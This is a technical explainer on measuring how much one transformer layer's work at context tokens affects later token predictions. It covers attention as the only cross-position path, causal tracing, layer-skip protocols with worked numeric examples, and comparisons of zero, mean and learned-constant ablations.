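# Measuring How Much One Layer of a Language Model Affects Later Token Predictions

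## How a layer's work at one token can reach later tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost all of these models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. The layers share one design but have different weights, which they acquire in training. A small open model may have 32 layers, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. What each layer contributes is an open research question, and it matters in practice because every layer uses memory and computing time for each token.

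One way to study a layer is to alter its work while the model processes the first part of a text (the context tokens), leave everything else in place, and measure how much the model's predictions for the later part change. The size of this change is the layer's future effect. A large effect means that the later predictions depended on what the layer did with the context. To interpret the effect, we need to know how a layer's work at one token can reach another token. In a standard transformer, it can do so by only one path inside the network.

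### From a token to a prediction

The models are decoder-only transformers, which process a text from left to right and produce, at every position, a probability for each token that could come next. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

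A layer has two sublayers. Attention gathers information from other positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at a single position. Write h(l) for the residual stream as it enters layer l, a(l) for the output of attention and m(l) for the output of the MLP. At each position the update is then

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

In most models, the MLP takes h(l) + a(l) as input, so it can use what attention has just added; a few designs run attention and the MLP in parallel. In both cases, the layer contribution is the output state minus the input state, h(l+1) − h(l) = a(l) + m(l). Skipping a layer removes this contribution and passes h(l) on unchanged.

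After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The experiments compare these probability distributions with and without the intervention.

### Attention is the only way across

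The MLP handles each position by itself, and so do the normalization steps that rescale the vectors between sublayers. Attention is different. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. At position t, the head compares its query q(t) with the key k(s) of every position s up to and including t, and converts the matches into weights:

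w(t,s) = exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(r)/√d), with the sum over all r ≤ t

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head multiplies each value v(s) by its weight, sums the results, applies another linear map, and adds the output to the residual stream at t. Position t is then said to "read" position s. The causal mask restricts the head to positions up to t, so a change at one token cannot affect the predictions at earlier tokens. The keys and values of past tokens also stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

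In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a precise version of the claim that only attention carries information between positions, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. For a single head, they took the derivative of the output at position t with respect to the state at an earlier position s. That state can affect the output through its value and its key, and both terms of the derivative include the attention weight w(t,s) as a factor. Applying this result across layers, they showed that a small change to some earlier tokens has no first-order effect on a later state unless a chain of attention links leads from those tokens to that state, possibly through tokens in between. In the open model Qwen3-8B, the direct links from a passage in the prompt to the positions that predict the output carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing that passage. Much of the rest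 presumably passed through intermediate tokens.

The theorem does not cover hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers. State-space layers carry a running summary of the text from position to position, which gives a layer's work at one token a second internal path to later tokens.

### Two uses of one state

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) points out that the residual stream at position t has two uses. It feeds the model's prediction at t, and in every layer it also supplies the key and value that attention at later positions can use. A layer might have a large effect on the prediction at t but none on later predictions, if what it adds helps predict the next token but is never used at later positions.

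The training signal at a position has two parts, one from the prediction error there and one from errors at later positions, which arrives through the keys and values. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) suspected that the two parts compete. To test this, they built a transformer in which an extra token follows every input token and makes the prediction, while only the input tokens leave lasting entries in the KV cache. At 1.68 billion parameters, the loss on held-out text fell from 2.458 to 2.390. Most of that gain came from the extra computation step, since a control model with the extra step but without the separation reached 2.410. The remaining 0.02 is small, but a gap of about that size appeared at all five model sizes they trained.

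Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, studied the related question of whether a model computes things at t specifically for use at later positions, or whether later positions only use by-products of the computation for t. The information takes the same route in both cases, and a measurement of future effect includes either.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) presents a language model as a grid, with token positions along the bottom and layers stacked upward, in which information flows only up and to the right. Suppose layer 20 of a 32-layer model adds something at the fifth token. Layer 20's own keys and values at that token are computed from the layer's input, so they do not contain the addition. The keys and values of layer 21 do, and a later token can pick it up there or in any of the eleven layers above. Later tokens can pick up what layer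 31 adds only at layer 32. They cannot pick up what layer 32 adds at any layer, so its future effect is exactly zero on any text. Some decline in future effect toward the top layers may therefore come from how the layers are connected, regardless of what the late layers compute.

The same wiring prevents early layers from using the results of late ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head in layer 3, which can read preceding tokens only in their state at that layer. If the model works something out at an earlier position in layer 25, the head must do without it unless the model also works it out in a lower layer. This can lead to wrong answers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites an experiment on questions that take two steps of reasoning, such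 as finding a person and then a fact about that person. Some failures arose because the model finished the first step in too late a layer to complete the second. Feeding the late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of them.

### Teacher forcing closes the outside route

When a model generates text, information can also pass from one position to the next outside the layers. The final state at one position yields a probability distribution over tokens, the software picks a token from it, and that token becomes the next input. Tirosh and colleagues stress that this channel is narrow, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

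Skipping a layer can change which word the model generates, which complicates the measurement. If the altered model generates "no" where the intact model generates "yes", the two models process different texts from then on. Comparing their later predictions mixes the layer's internal effect with the effects of the changed word.

Experimenters avoid this by teacher forcing. They feed the same fixed text to both versions of the model and record the predicted distribution at each position, without using it to choose the next token. The name comes from training, where a model also receives the true preceding tokens regardless of what it would have predicted. Because both versions receive the same tokens, any difference between their predictions after the last altered position must have come through attention. The method also takes little compute, because one pass over the text gives the predictions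 at all positions. However, the result only covers predictions about a given text. Two models whose distributions differ only slightly at each step may still write quite different things when they generate freely.

### Why experimenters intervene

Probing is a common method that is simpler than intervening in the model because it only reads the model's internal states. Researchers train a small classifier to predict some property of the text, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from those states. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) objected that a successful probe shows only a correlation, since the states may contain the information by coincidence, without the model using it.

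Attention weights do not settle the matter either, even though they are part of the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Xu and colleagues constructed heads that put almost all their weight on one token, yet whose output stays the same, to first order, when that token's state changes, because the value map discards what the head attends to. They also constructed a case in which a token receives a weight of only about two billionths, but changing it flips the model's output because the change also gives the token a different key, which draws attention. This second case may be rare in practice, since each of 11,746 prompt passages that affected Qwen3-8B's output received a weight of at least 0.01 from at least 11 heads. The first case is a bigger problem for judging importance from attention weights, because Xu and colleagues found real prompts with passages that the model attends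 to but does not use.

An intervention avoids the problem by changing the component and running the model again. The oldest kind is ablation, which removes a component's output, for instance by setting it to zero. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal state in one run with a state from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. The experimenter saves the internal states from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one state with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the probability of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the overwritten state carries information about the landmark. Zeroing the same state could also disturb other information, such as the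 fact that the text is in English.

### Causal tracing and its question

Interventions like this came into language model research largely through causal mediation analysis, a statistical method. In the textbook example, a drug for an illness gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the illness. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a prediction.

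The study examined gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2. In one example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1, and that change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, the researchers kept the word "nurse" and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". A fairly small number of components accounted for much of the effect. Unlike in a drug trial, the researchers could observe the same case both with and without the treatment.

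Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned this into causal tracing, a search for the place where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
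3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter resets one state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value and lets the computation continue from there.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus that in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the prediction comes from there. The strong effect at the subject was a new finding, and it came mostly from the MLPs, whose contributions peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

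*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the three runs to locate facts in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Researchers now use the name inconsistently. Some apply it only to the version with random noise and others to any restoration of clean states in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the name at all.

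Causal tracing is used to find which state carries a particular fact. To measure future effect, we instead take an intact run, remove one layer's contribution at many context tokens together, and measure how much the predictions at later positions change. The predictions can be about anything, and the measurement doesn't require a correct answer.

Restoring a state tests whether it is enough to bring a behavior back, while removing something tests whether the behavior needs it, so the results of one cannot stand in for the other. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that must both work for the output to be correct. When both are corrupted, restoring only one does not help, yet damaging either one in an intact model breaks the output. The two methods also change different things. The state that Meng and colleagues restored in layer 15 is a running sum of the embedding and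 everything the layers up to that point have added, so the 8.7 points are the effect of the whole sum. Measuring how much of that effect came from layer 15 itself requires removing its layer contribution and leaving the rest of the sum in place.

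## The measurement step by step

The usual way to measure a future effect comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts, who published it in 2025. It needs a fixed text and an open model, because the experimenter has to read and overwrite internal states. The experimenter picks one layer, s, and one position in the text, the pivot t_s, and removes the layer's contribution at every token up to the pivot and nowhere else. (In the attention formula above, s was a position. From here on it is the skipped layer.) The steps are:

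1. Run the text through the intact model. Save the state h(l) that enters each layer l at each position, and the predicted distribution y at each position.
2. Choose a pivot position t_s inside the text.
3. Run the same text again, but at every position up to and including t_s, pass the input of layer s on unchanged. After t_s, let layer s work as usual.
4. Let all the layers above s run normally, at every position, on whatever states now reach them. Save the new states h′(l) and the new distributions y′.
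5. Compare the two runs at positions after t_s only.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every layer, and the whole procedure for more pivots and more texts.

In symbols, the skip in step 3 is h′(s+1) = h′(s) for all positions t ≤ t_s. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied these steps to protein language models, transformers that process chains of amino acids instead of words. They chose the pivot at random, but never at the start or end of the sequence, so that it always had tokens on both sides.

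Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the pivot is at token 60. The experimenter skips layer s at positions 1 to 60 and compares predictions at positions 61 to 100. The experimenter excludes the prediction at position 60, even though it is about token 61, because layer s was skipped at that position. A change there could come directly from the skip, without any information passing between tokens. The first prediction compared is the one at position 61, about token 62.

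### What differs in the second run

The skip removes only what layer s adds to the residual stream at the context tokens. The two runs are identical below layer s, so layer s receives the same states and computes the same keys and values in both, even at the context tokens. Tokens after the pivot can still attend to those keys and values, and layer s adds the same vector at those tokens in both runs. Software that saved time by not running layer s on the prompt at all would make a bigger change, because later tokens would have no keys and values from the prompt to attend to in that layer.

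At later tokens, the runs can first differ in layer s+1, where the keys and values of the context tokens lack the contribution of layer s. The difference enters the later token's residual stream and becomes part of the input to the MLPs in that layer and all higher ones. It also changes the later token's queries, and so what the token attends to, as well as the keys and values that still later tokens use.

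Layer s+1 receives an unusual input at each context token, so it and every layer above it may add something different from what they added in the intact run. The measured effect therefore includes both the loss of layer s's contribution and the changes in what the layers above add. Those changes can make the effect larger or smaller.

The procedure also works for a single sublayer. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) skipped attention sublayers as well as whole layers. In a standard layer, the MLP runs after attention, so removing the attention output a(s) also changes the MLP's input and may change its output m(s). The effects of skipping the two sublayers separately therefore need not add up to the effect of skipping the whole layer.

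### Two readouts

The saved states and distributions allow two comparisons. One asks how much each later layer changes what it adds. For a layer l above s and a position after the pivot, it is

change in layer l = ‖[h(l+1) − h(l)] − [h′(l+1) − h′(l)]‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

The double bars stand for the Euclidean length of a vector. The numerator is the length of the difference between what layer l adds in the two runs, and the denominator is the length of what it adds in the intact run. A value of 0 means the layer adds the same vector in both runs. The value would be 1 if the layer added nothing in the other run, and 2 if it added the exact opposite of what it adds in the intact run.

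The formula compares contributions instead of states because each state includes everything that earlier layers added. Suppose skipping layer 5 changes what layer 6 adds at a later token, but not what layers 7 to 32 add. The change from layer 6 stays in the stream, so the states after layers 6 to 32 would all differ, while the contributions would differ only at layer 6, the only layer that reacted to the skip.

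This readout gives one number for each pair of a skipped layer and a higher layer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and papers usually show the numbers as a triangular heat map.

The other readout is the change in the output probabilities, ‖y − y′‖, at positions after the pivot. It gives one number per skipped layer, and plotting these numbers from the first layer to the last gives the depth profile. The measure runs from 0, when the two distributions are the same, to √2 (about 1.41), when the intact and altered models assign probability 1 to different tokens. Other measures of the distance between distributions, such as the KL divergence, can replace it without changing the rest of the protocol.

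The heat map can show an effect even when the predictions don't change. This happens when a later layer changes what it adds in a direction that the output matrix discards, or when a layer above cancels the change. Conversely, a small relative change in the last few layers may move a lot of probability between two tokens that are almost equally likely.

Each readout produces a value for every later position, pivot and text, and the experimenter has to reduce these to one. For their heat maps, Kapl and colleagues take the maximum over all three. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) also reports the maximum. A cell in such a heat map therefore shows the strongest effect found, which may be much larger than the typical effect.

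### A worked example

In a real model, each state is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, this example uses a toy model with three layers in which every state is a single number. The text has one context token and one token after it.

The context token's state starts at 1. The three layers add 2, 1 and 4 to it, so the states entering layers 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3 and 4, and the final state is 8. The next token's state starts at 0. In each layer, the next token reads the context state entering that layer and adds half of it to its own state. It adds 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and ends at 4.

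If we skip layer 1 at the context token only, the context states entering the three layers are 1, 1 and 2, so the next token adds 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and ends at 2 instead of 4. Skipping layer 2 gives context states of 1, 3 and 3, and the next token ends at 3.5. Skipping layer 3 changes the context token's final state from 8 to 4, but the states entering the three layers are still 1, 3 and 4, so the next token still ends at 4.

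To turn these numbers into predictions, suppose that there are only two possible words and that the final number x is the logit of one against the other. The probability of the favored word is then 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 98.2% in the intact run. After a skip of layer 1 it is 88.1%. The KL divergence from the intact to the altered distribution is

0.982 × ln(0.982/0.881) + 0.018 × ln(0.018/0.119) ≈ 0.107 − 0.034 = 0.073 nats

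where nats are the units that result from using natural logarithms. The table gives the results for all three layers.

| Layer skipped at the context token | What the layer adds there | Next token ends at | Change | Probability of the favored word | KL divergence (nats) | Euclidean change in probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 4 | – | 98.2% | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.073 | 0.143 |
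| 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 97.1% | 0.0026 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 |

Layer 3 makes the largest update but has no future effect, while layer 1 has the largest future effect with an update half that size. The layers rank in the same order in every column of effects, but the ratios between them differ. Layer 1's effect is four times layer 2's when measured by the change in the logit, and about 28 times when measured by KL divergence.

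We can also compute the other readout, the relative change in later contributions, from these numbers. Skipping layer 1 reduces layer 2's contribution at the next token from 1.5 to 0.5, a relative change of 0.67, and layer 3's from 2 to 1, a relative change of 0.5. Skipping layer 2 reduces layer 3's contribution from 2 to 1.5, a relative change of 0.25.

### The rule behind the numbers

A short derivation shows where these effects come from. Let c(l) be the state of the context token as it enters layer l, let u(k) be the update that layer k makes to it, and let r(l) be the weight with which the next token reads the context state in layer l. In the example, every r(l) is one half. The context state entering layer l is the starting state plus all the updates made below:

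c(l) = c(1) + u(1) + … + u(l−1)

The next token starts at 0 and ends at the weighted sum of everything it read:

x = r(1)c(1) + r(2)c(2) + … + r(L)c(L)

where L is the number of layers. Skipping layer s takes u(s) out of the context state in every layer above s and leaves the context states in layers 1 to s alone. The final number therefore falls by

effect of layer s = u(s) × [r(s+1) + … + r(L)]

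A layer's effect is its update multiplied by the sum of the reading weights of the layers above it. In the example, this gives 2 × (½ + ½) = 2 for layer 1, 1 × ½ = 0.5 for layer 2, and 4 × 0 = 0 for layer 3.

According to this rule, a depth profile depends on both how much a layer writes and how much the layers above it read. If all 32 layers made the same update and all the reading weights were equal, the effect of layer s would be proportional to 32 − s. Layer 1 would get 31 units, layer 16 would get 16 and layer 31 would get 1. The profile would fall in a straight line to zero even though every layer made the same update. Different reading weights would give a different shape. If the next token in the example read the context token only in layer 3, with a weight of 1, the effects of layers 1 and 2 would equal their updates, 2 and 1, and the effect of layer 3 would be 0.

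With several context tokens, the effects add up and can cancel. Suppose layer s adds 2 to one context token and −2 to another, and both contribute to the next token with the same weights. Skipping the layer at either token alone would change the next token, but skipping it at both would change nothing. The protocol always skips the layer at all context tokens together, so it would measure an effect of zero in the toy model.

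When the states are vectors, each reading weight becomes a matrix that combines the attention weight with the linear maps a head applies to what it reads. Even a large update can then have no effect, if the matrices in the layers above it map it to zero.

In a real transformer, the rule is only a rough guide, for three reasons. First, the updates are not fixed, because each layer computes its update from the state it receives. Second, the reading weights are not fixed, because changing a context state changes its key and therefore how much attention it receives. Third, each sublayer rescales the state to a standard size before using it, so the same update makes less difference when the residual stream vector is large.

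### Why the last layer always scores zero

As in the toy model, the measured effect of the last layer is zero in a standard transformer, because the computations at later tokens cannot use what that layer adds. The proof for the full protocol follows.

Skipping the last layer, L, at all positions up to the pivot leaves the predictions after the pivot unchanged (y′ = y), however much layer L contributed at the context tokens. The skip changes the output of layer L at those positions, but the states that enter layer L are the same as in the intact run at every position, because they come from earlier layers and teacher forcing keeps the later tokens the same. After the pivot, layer L therefore produces the same outputs as in the intact run. The final normalization and the output matrix process each position separately, so they cannot carry a change from a context token to a later one.

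The argument holds however layer L moves information between positions, as long as the layer uses only the states that enter it. A state-space layer at the top of a hybrid model would have the same zero effect if the experimenter removed only what it adds to the residual stream.

The argument also applies to models that do not process text from left to right. Most of the protein models that Siji and colleagues studied predict masked tokens from the context on both sides, so they have no later tokens in the usual sense. The researchers masked 15% of the tokens, then skipped the layer at a random 20% to 80% of the masked positions and a similar share of the unmasked ones. They measured the effect at the remaining masked positions. Skipping the last layer at some positions cannot affect the others, for the same reason as before.

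This known answer makes a good test of the software. If a program reports a future effect for the last layer that is clearly larger than rounding error, the program has a bug. A likely mistake is including the pivot among the measured positions. Hu and colleagues print the measured range as t ≥ t_s, which includes the pivot, but they describe these positions as the subsequent tokens. Siji and colleagues and Kapl and colleagues both start the range strictly after the pivot, so the ≥ is probably a misprint. In the worked example, skipping layers 1, 2 and 3 changes the final state of the context token itself by 2, 1 and 4, so counting that token would take layer 3 from no effect to the largest effect of the three.

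### Skipping the layer at every position

In another version, which has no pivot, the experimenter skips layer s at all positions and measures the change at all positions. Kapl and colleagues call this the current setting, and the version with a pivot the future setting. In the worked example, the next token now loses what layer s would have added to it directly, as well as what the layers above would have passed to it from the context token.

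| Layer skipped | Change at the context token, skipped everywhere | Change at the next token, skipped everywhere | Change at the next token, skipped at the context token only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If we report the larger of the two changes for each layer, the all-position version gives 2.5, 2 and 4. Layer 3 ranks as the most important layer here but the least important in the future-only version.

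Both results are correct. The all-position version measures the layer's effect on every prediction, including the one at the same position, while the future-only version measures only its effect on predictions at later positions. A layer that scores high on the first and low on the second mostly adjusts the prediction of the next token.

Subtracting one score from the other does not, in general, give a layer's contribution to the prediction at its own position. In a real model, the layers above react differently when a contribution is removed at some positions than when it is removed at all of them. The maxima may also come from different positions, as they do here for layer 3. The subtraction does work at the next token of the toy model, where the difference for layer 1 between 2.5 and 2 is the 0.5 that the layer adds to that prediction.

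A common experiment removes a layer and counts how many benchmark questions the model answers correctly without it. Kapl and colleagues also ran such tests, and note that the division into current and future effects does not apply to them. The layer is missing both while the model processes the question and while it writes the answer, so a drop in accuracy does not show whether the model needed the layer's work on the question when writing the answer.

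### Propagated and local effects

In the steps so far, the altered states pass through the rest of the network. Papers call the result the propagated effect. It shows how much layer l changes when layer s is missing, but not whether layer l uses the output of layer s directly. Layer l may change only because the layers between them changed.

The local effect measures how layer s directly affects one later layer l. The experimenter takes the saved states from the intact run, subtracts layer s's contribution from the input of layer l, and runs layer l once on the altered input. The experimenter then records the relative change in what layer l adds, without passing the altered output on to layer l+1. For the next target layer, the experimenter starts again from the intact states.

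The future-only version subtracts only at context tokens. The input of layer l at later tokens stays intact, so any change in what layer l adds there must come through its own attention to the context tokens. In the propagated effect, what layer l adds at a later token may change simply because a lower layer's attention changed the input to layer l's MLP.

In the worked example, the propagated and local effects are equal because the updates at the context token are fixed numbers. In both cases, skipping layer 1 changes layer 3's contribution at the next token by 50%. The effects differ if layer 2 instead adds one third of the state it receives at the context token. In the intact run that state is 3, so layer 2 still adds 1. If we skip layer 1, layer 2 receives 1 and adds only a third. The context state entering layer 3 is then 1.33 instead of 4, so layer 3 adds 0.67 at the next token instead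 of 2. The propagated effect is therefore a relative change of 0.67. For the local effect, we subtract layer 1's update of 2 from the saved state of 4, which leaves 2, so layer 3 adds 1 and the relative change is 0.5. The propagated effect is larger because it includes the change in layer 2's update.

Layer 2's reaction can also offset the loss of layer 1. If layer 2 always raised the context state to exactly 4, it would fully compensate for the loss before layer 3 read the state. The propagated effect on layer 3 would then be zero, while the local effect would still be 0.5.

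Kapl and colleagues used both versions on models that grow during training. Such a model starts with a few layers, and the researchers periodically insert copies of its middle layers, four at a time. In the propagated version, apart from the earliest layers, skipping the second layer of a block of four disturbed later tokens the most, and the change was often largest in the layer just above. The local version showed that the third layer of each middle block drew directly on almost all the layers before it, which the propagated version had not made clear.

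The formula for the local effect in the original 2025 paper very likely contains a misprint. As printed, it subtracts h(s), the state that enters layer s, instead of h(s+1) − h(s), the contribution of layer s. Kapl and colleagues, who adopted the default configuration of the original code, write that they "subtract the stored contribution of s".

The printed formula would also defeat the purpose of the measurement, because it would keep the contribution of layer s, which is supposed to be removed. The state entering layer l is the state entering layer s, h(s), plus the contributions of layers s to l−1. Subtracting h(s) would therefore remove only the embedding and what the layers below s added. In the worked example, the correct local test of layer 2 on layer 3 subtracts layer 2's update of 1, which changes the context state from 4 to 3. The printed formula changes it from 4 to 1, leaving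 only layer 2's update.

### What a depth profile costs

For one text and one pivot, a propagated depth profile takes one intact run plus one altered run for each of the L layers, or L + 1 forward passes. A 32-layer model therefore needs 33 passes, and Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model that Hu and colleagues tested, has 64 layers and needs 65. Further pivots in the same text can share the intact run, so P pivots take 1 + P × L passes. A study of a 32-layer model with 20 texts and five pivots in each would need 20 × (1 + 5 × 32) = 3,220 passes.

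Reusing the saved states saves about half the computation. The intact run already provides everything up to and including layer s, so the altered run can start at layer s+1, and the last layer needs no altered run. For one pivot in a 32-layer model, this reduces the number of layer computations from 1,056 to 528.

Several pivots can also share one run per layer, in which the experimenter skips layer s at every position. Because of the causal mask, the states at positions up to a pivot are the same whether the experimenter skips the layer only at those positions or throughout the text. The shared run therefore provides the altered keys and values for every pivot, and the experimenter has to rerun the model only on the tokens after each one. The same run also gives the all-position measurement.

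Local effects take even less computation, since each pair of layers requires running only one layer once. For each text and pivot, the 496 pairs in a 32-layer model take about as much computation as 15.5 full passes.

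## What replaces the layer's output

Skipping a layer removes its contribution without replacing it. The experimenter could instead insert the layer's average contribution, or overwrite the whole state at the context tokens with noise or with a state from another text. These methods leave different information available to later tokens, so whether a layer looks important can depend on the method used.

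The interventions in the table below differ in how much they replace. A layer skip, mean ablation and a learned constant replace only what one layer adds to the residual stream. Erasure, random vectors and swaps overwrite the whole residual stream at some depth k, including the embedding and everything added by the layers up to k. Freezing keeps the residual stream at depth k and removes what all the layers above k add.

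| Intervention at the context tokens | What it removes | What it keeps | What it means if later predictions stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer skip (zero ablation of a layer) | Everything the layer adds | The layer's input | Later tokens do not need what the layer adds |
| Mean ablation | The part of the contribution that varies with the text | The layer's average contribution | Later tokens do not need the varying part |
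| Learned constant | The varying part | The fixed vector that does the least damage | Later tokens need no information about the text from this layer |
| Residual erasure | All information in one token's state at depth k | Other tokens' states, and whatever later tokens read below k | Later tokens do not need to read that token above k |
| Random or shuffled vectors | All information in the context states at depth k | The length of each state, and whatever later tokens read below k | Later tokens do not need to read the context above k |
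| Freezing at depth k | The work of all layers above k on the context | The context states at depth k, which every higher layer can read | Later tokens do not need the context in a more processed form |
| Swap with another prompt at depth k | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they share | Later tokens do not need to read the difference above k |

The last column assumes that no later component made up for the change.

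### Replacing one layer's contribution

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, although it looks like a neutral replacement. A layer may add nearly the same vector at every token of every text. The layers above were trained on inputs that contain this vector, so removing it can disrupt them even though it carries no information about the text.

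*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over prompts and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. The same split works for a whole layer. In the toy model, inserting a value v in place of the layer's update u(s) gives

effect of layer s = [u(s) − v] × [r(s+1) + … + r(L)]

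A skip sets v to 0. Layer 1 added 2 to the context token, so skipping it changed the next token's final number by 2. Mean ablation sets v to the layer's average output over many texts. If that average is 1.5, mean ablation changes the final number by only 0.5. If a layer added exactly 2 to every token of every text, skipping it would still change the number by 2, but mean ablation would have no effect.

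Replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with averages give similar results in some models but not in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate the 1% of units most involved in grammatical agreement, then correlated the resulting drops in performance. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, but 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the first five families, the average activations are close to zero, so both methods insert almost the same value, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. The comparison covered small sets of units, so the results could be different for a whole layer.

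The choice of replacement matters more when the experimenter ablates many components at once. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), setting 71% to 95% of the connections between components to zero reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in every model with at least 410 million parameters. With averages instead of zeros, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the models. The paper attributes the near-zero accuracy to internal states unlike any the models normally produce.

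The result of mean ablation depends on which texts are used to compute the average. An average over math problems retains whatever the layer's outputs on those problems have in common, which may include information that the text is mathematics. Later predictions may therefore depend on the layer for that information even if replacing its output with this average doesn't change them.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or in a way that it never processed any training input. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least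 damage:

a* = the constant a that minimizes the average loss between the intact prediction and the prediction with a inserted

No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better. Resample ablation inserts the component's output from a randomly chosen input, so its average loss is an average of the losses from many constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

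No formula gives a*, so experimenters find it by training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, ending early if the loss on held-out examples stops improving.

Li and Janson tried the method on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the learned constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, most of the damage from the usual ablations is spoofing. The gap for zero ablation may be smaller in models whose average activations are closer to zero than GPT-2's.

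To measure a future effect with a learned constant, the experimenter would insert the constant only at the context tokens and train it on the predictions after the pivot. The result would show how much those predictions depend on the information this layer provides about the text. A layer that adds a large but fixed vector would score zero, so testing whether the model can do without the layer still requires skipping it.

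### Overwriting the context at a given depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used residual erasure to find how deep into the model a token is still used. They replaced one token's state at one layer with that layer's average state across all positions in a set of grade-school math problems. Later layers received this uninformative average, while earlier layers kept the token's original keys and values. They recorded the largest change in the predictions for the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, erasing any token of an arithmetic prompt changed the answer's probabilities when done at layers up to about the middle of the model, and had little effect at later layers.

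Erasure does not show which layer produced the information. If erasing a token at layer 12 changes the answer, the lost information may already have been in the token's embedding.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the states of all the previous tokens at once with noise. In one version they shuffled the entries of each state, and in the other they drew random numbers. Both versions kept the length of the original state. They compared this noise with freezing, in which every layer above k computes its keys and values for the previous tokens from their states at layer k. Freezing is therefore the same as skipping all the layers above k at those tokens.

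Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, with the math model Llemma-7B for arithmetic. These are small, older models, and the results may not hold for current ones. They measured the quality of the generated answers, which is a coarser measure than a change in probabilities. They altered every token before the current one, so the pivot moved forward with each token the model generated. The table shows where the altered models first performed about as well as the intact ones.

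| Task and model | Freezing | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals of 194 countries, three models | In about the top 50% of layers | In about the top 30% |
| One-digit arithmetic, Llemma-7B | In about the top 50% | In about the top 10% |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama2-7B | From layer 20 of 32 | From layers 25 to 27 |
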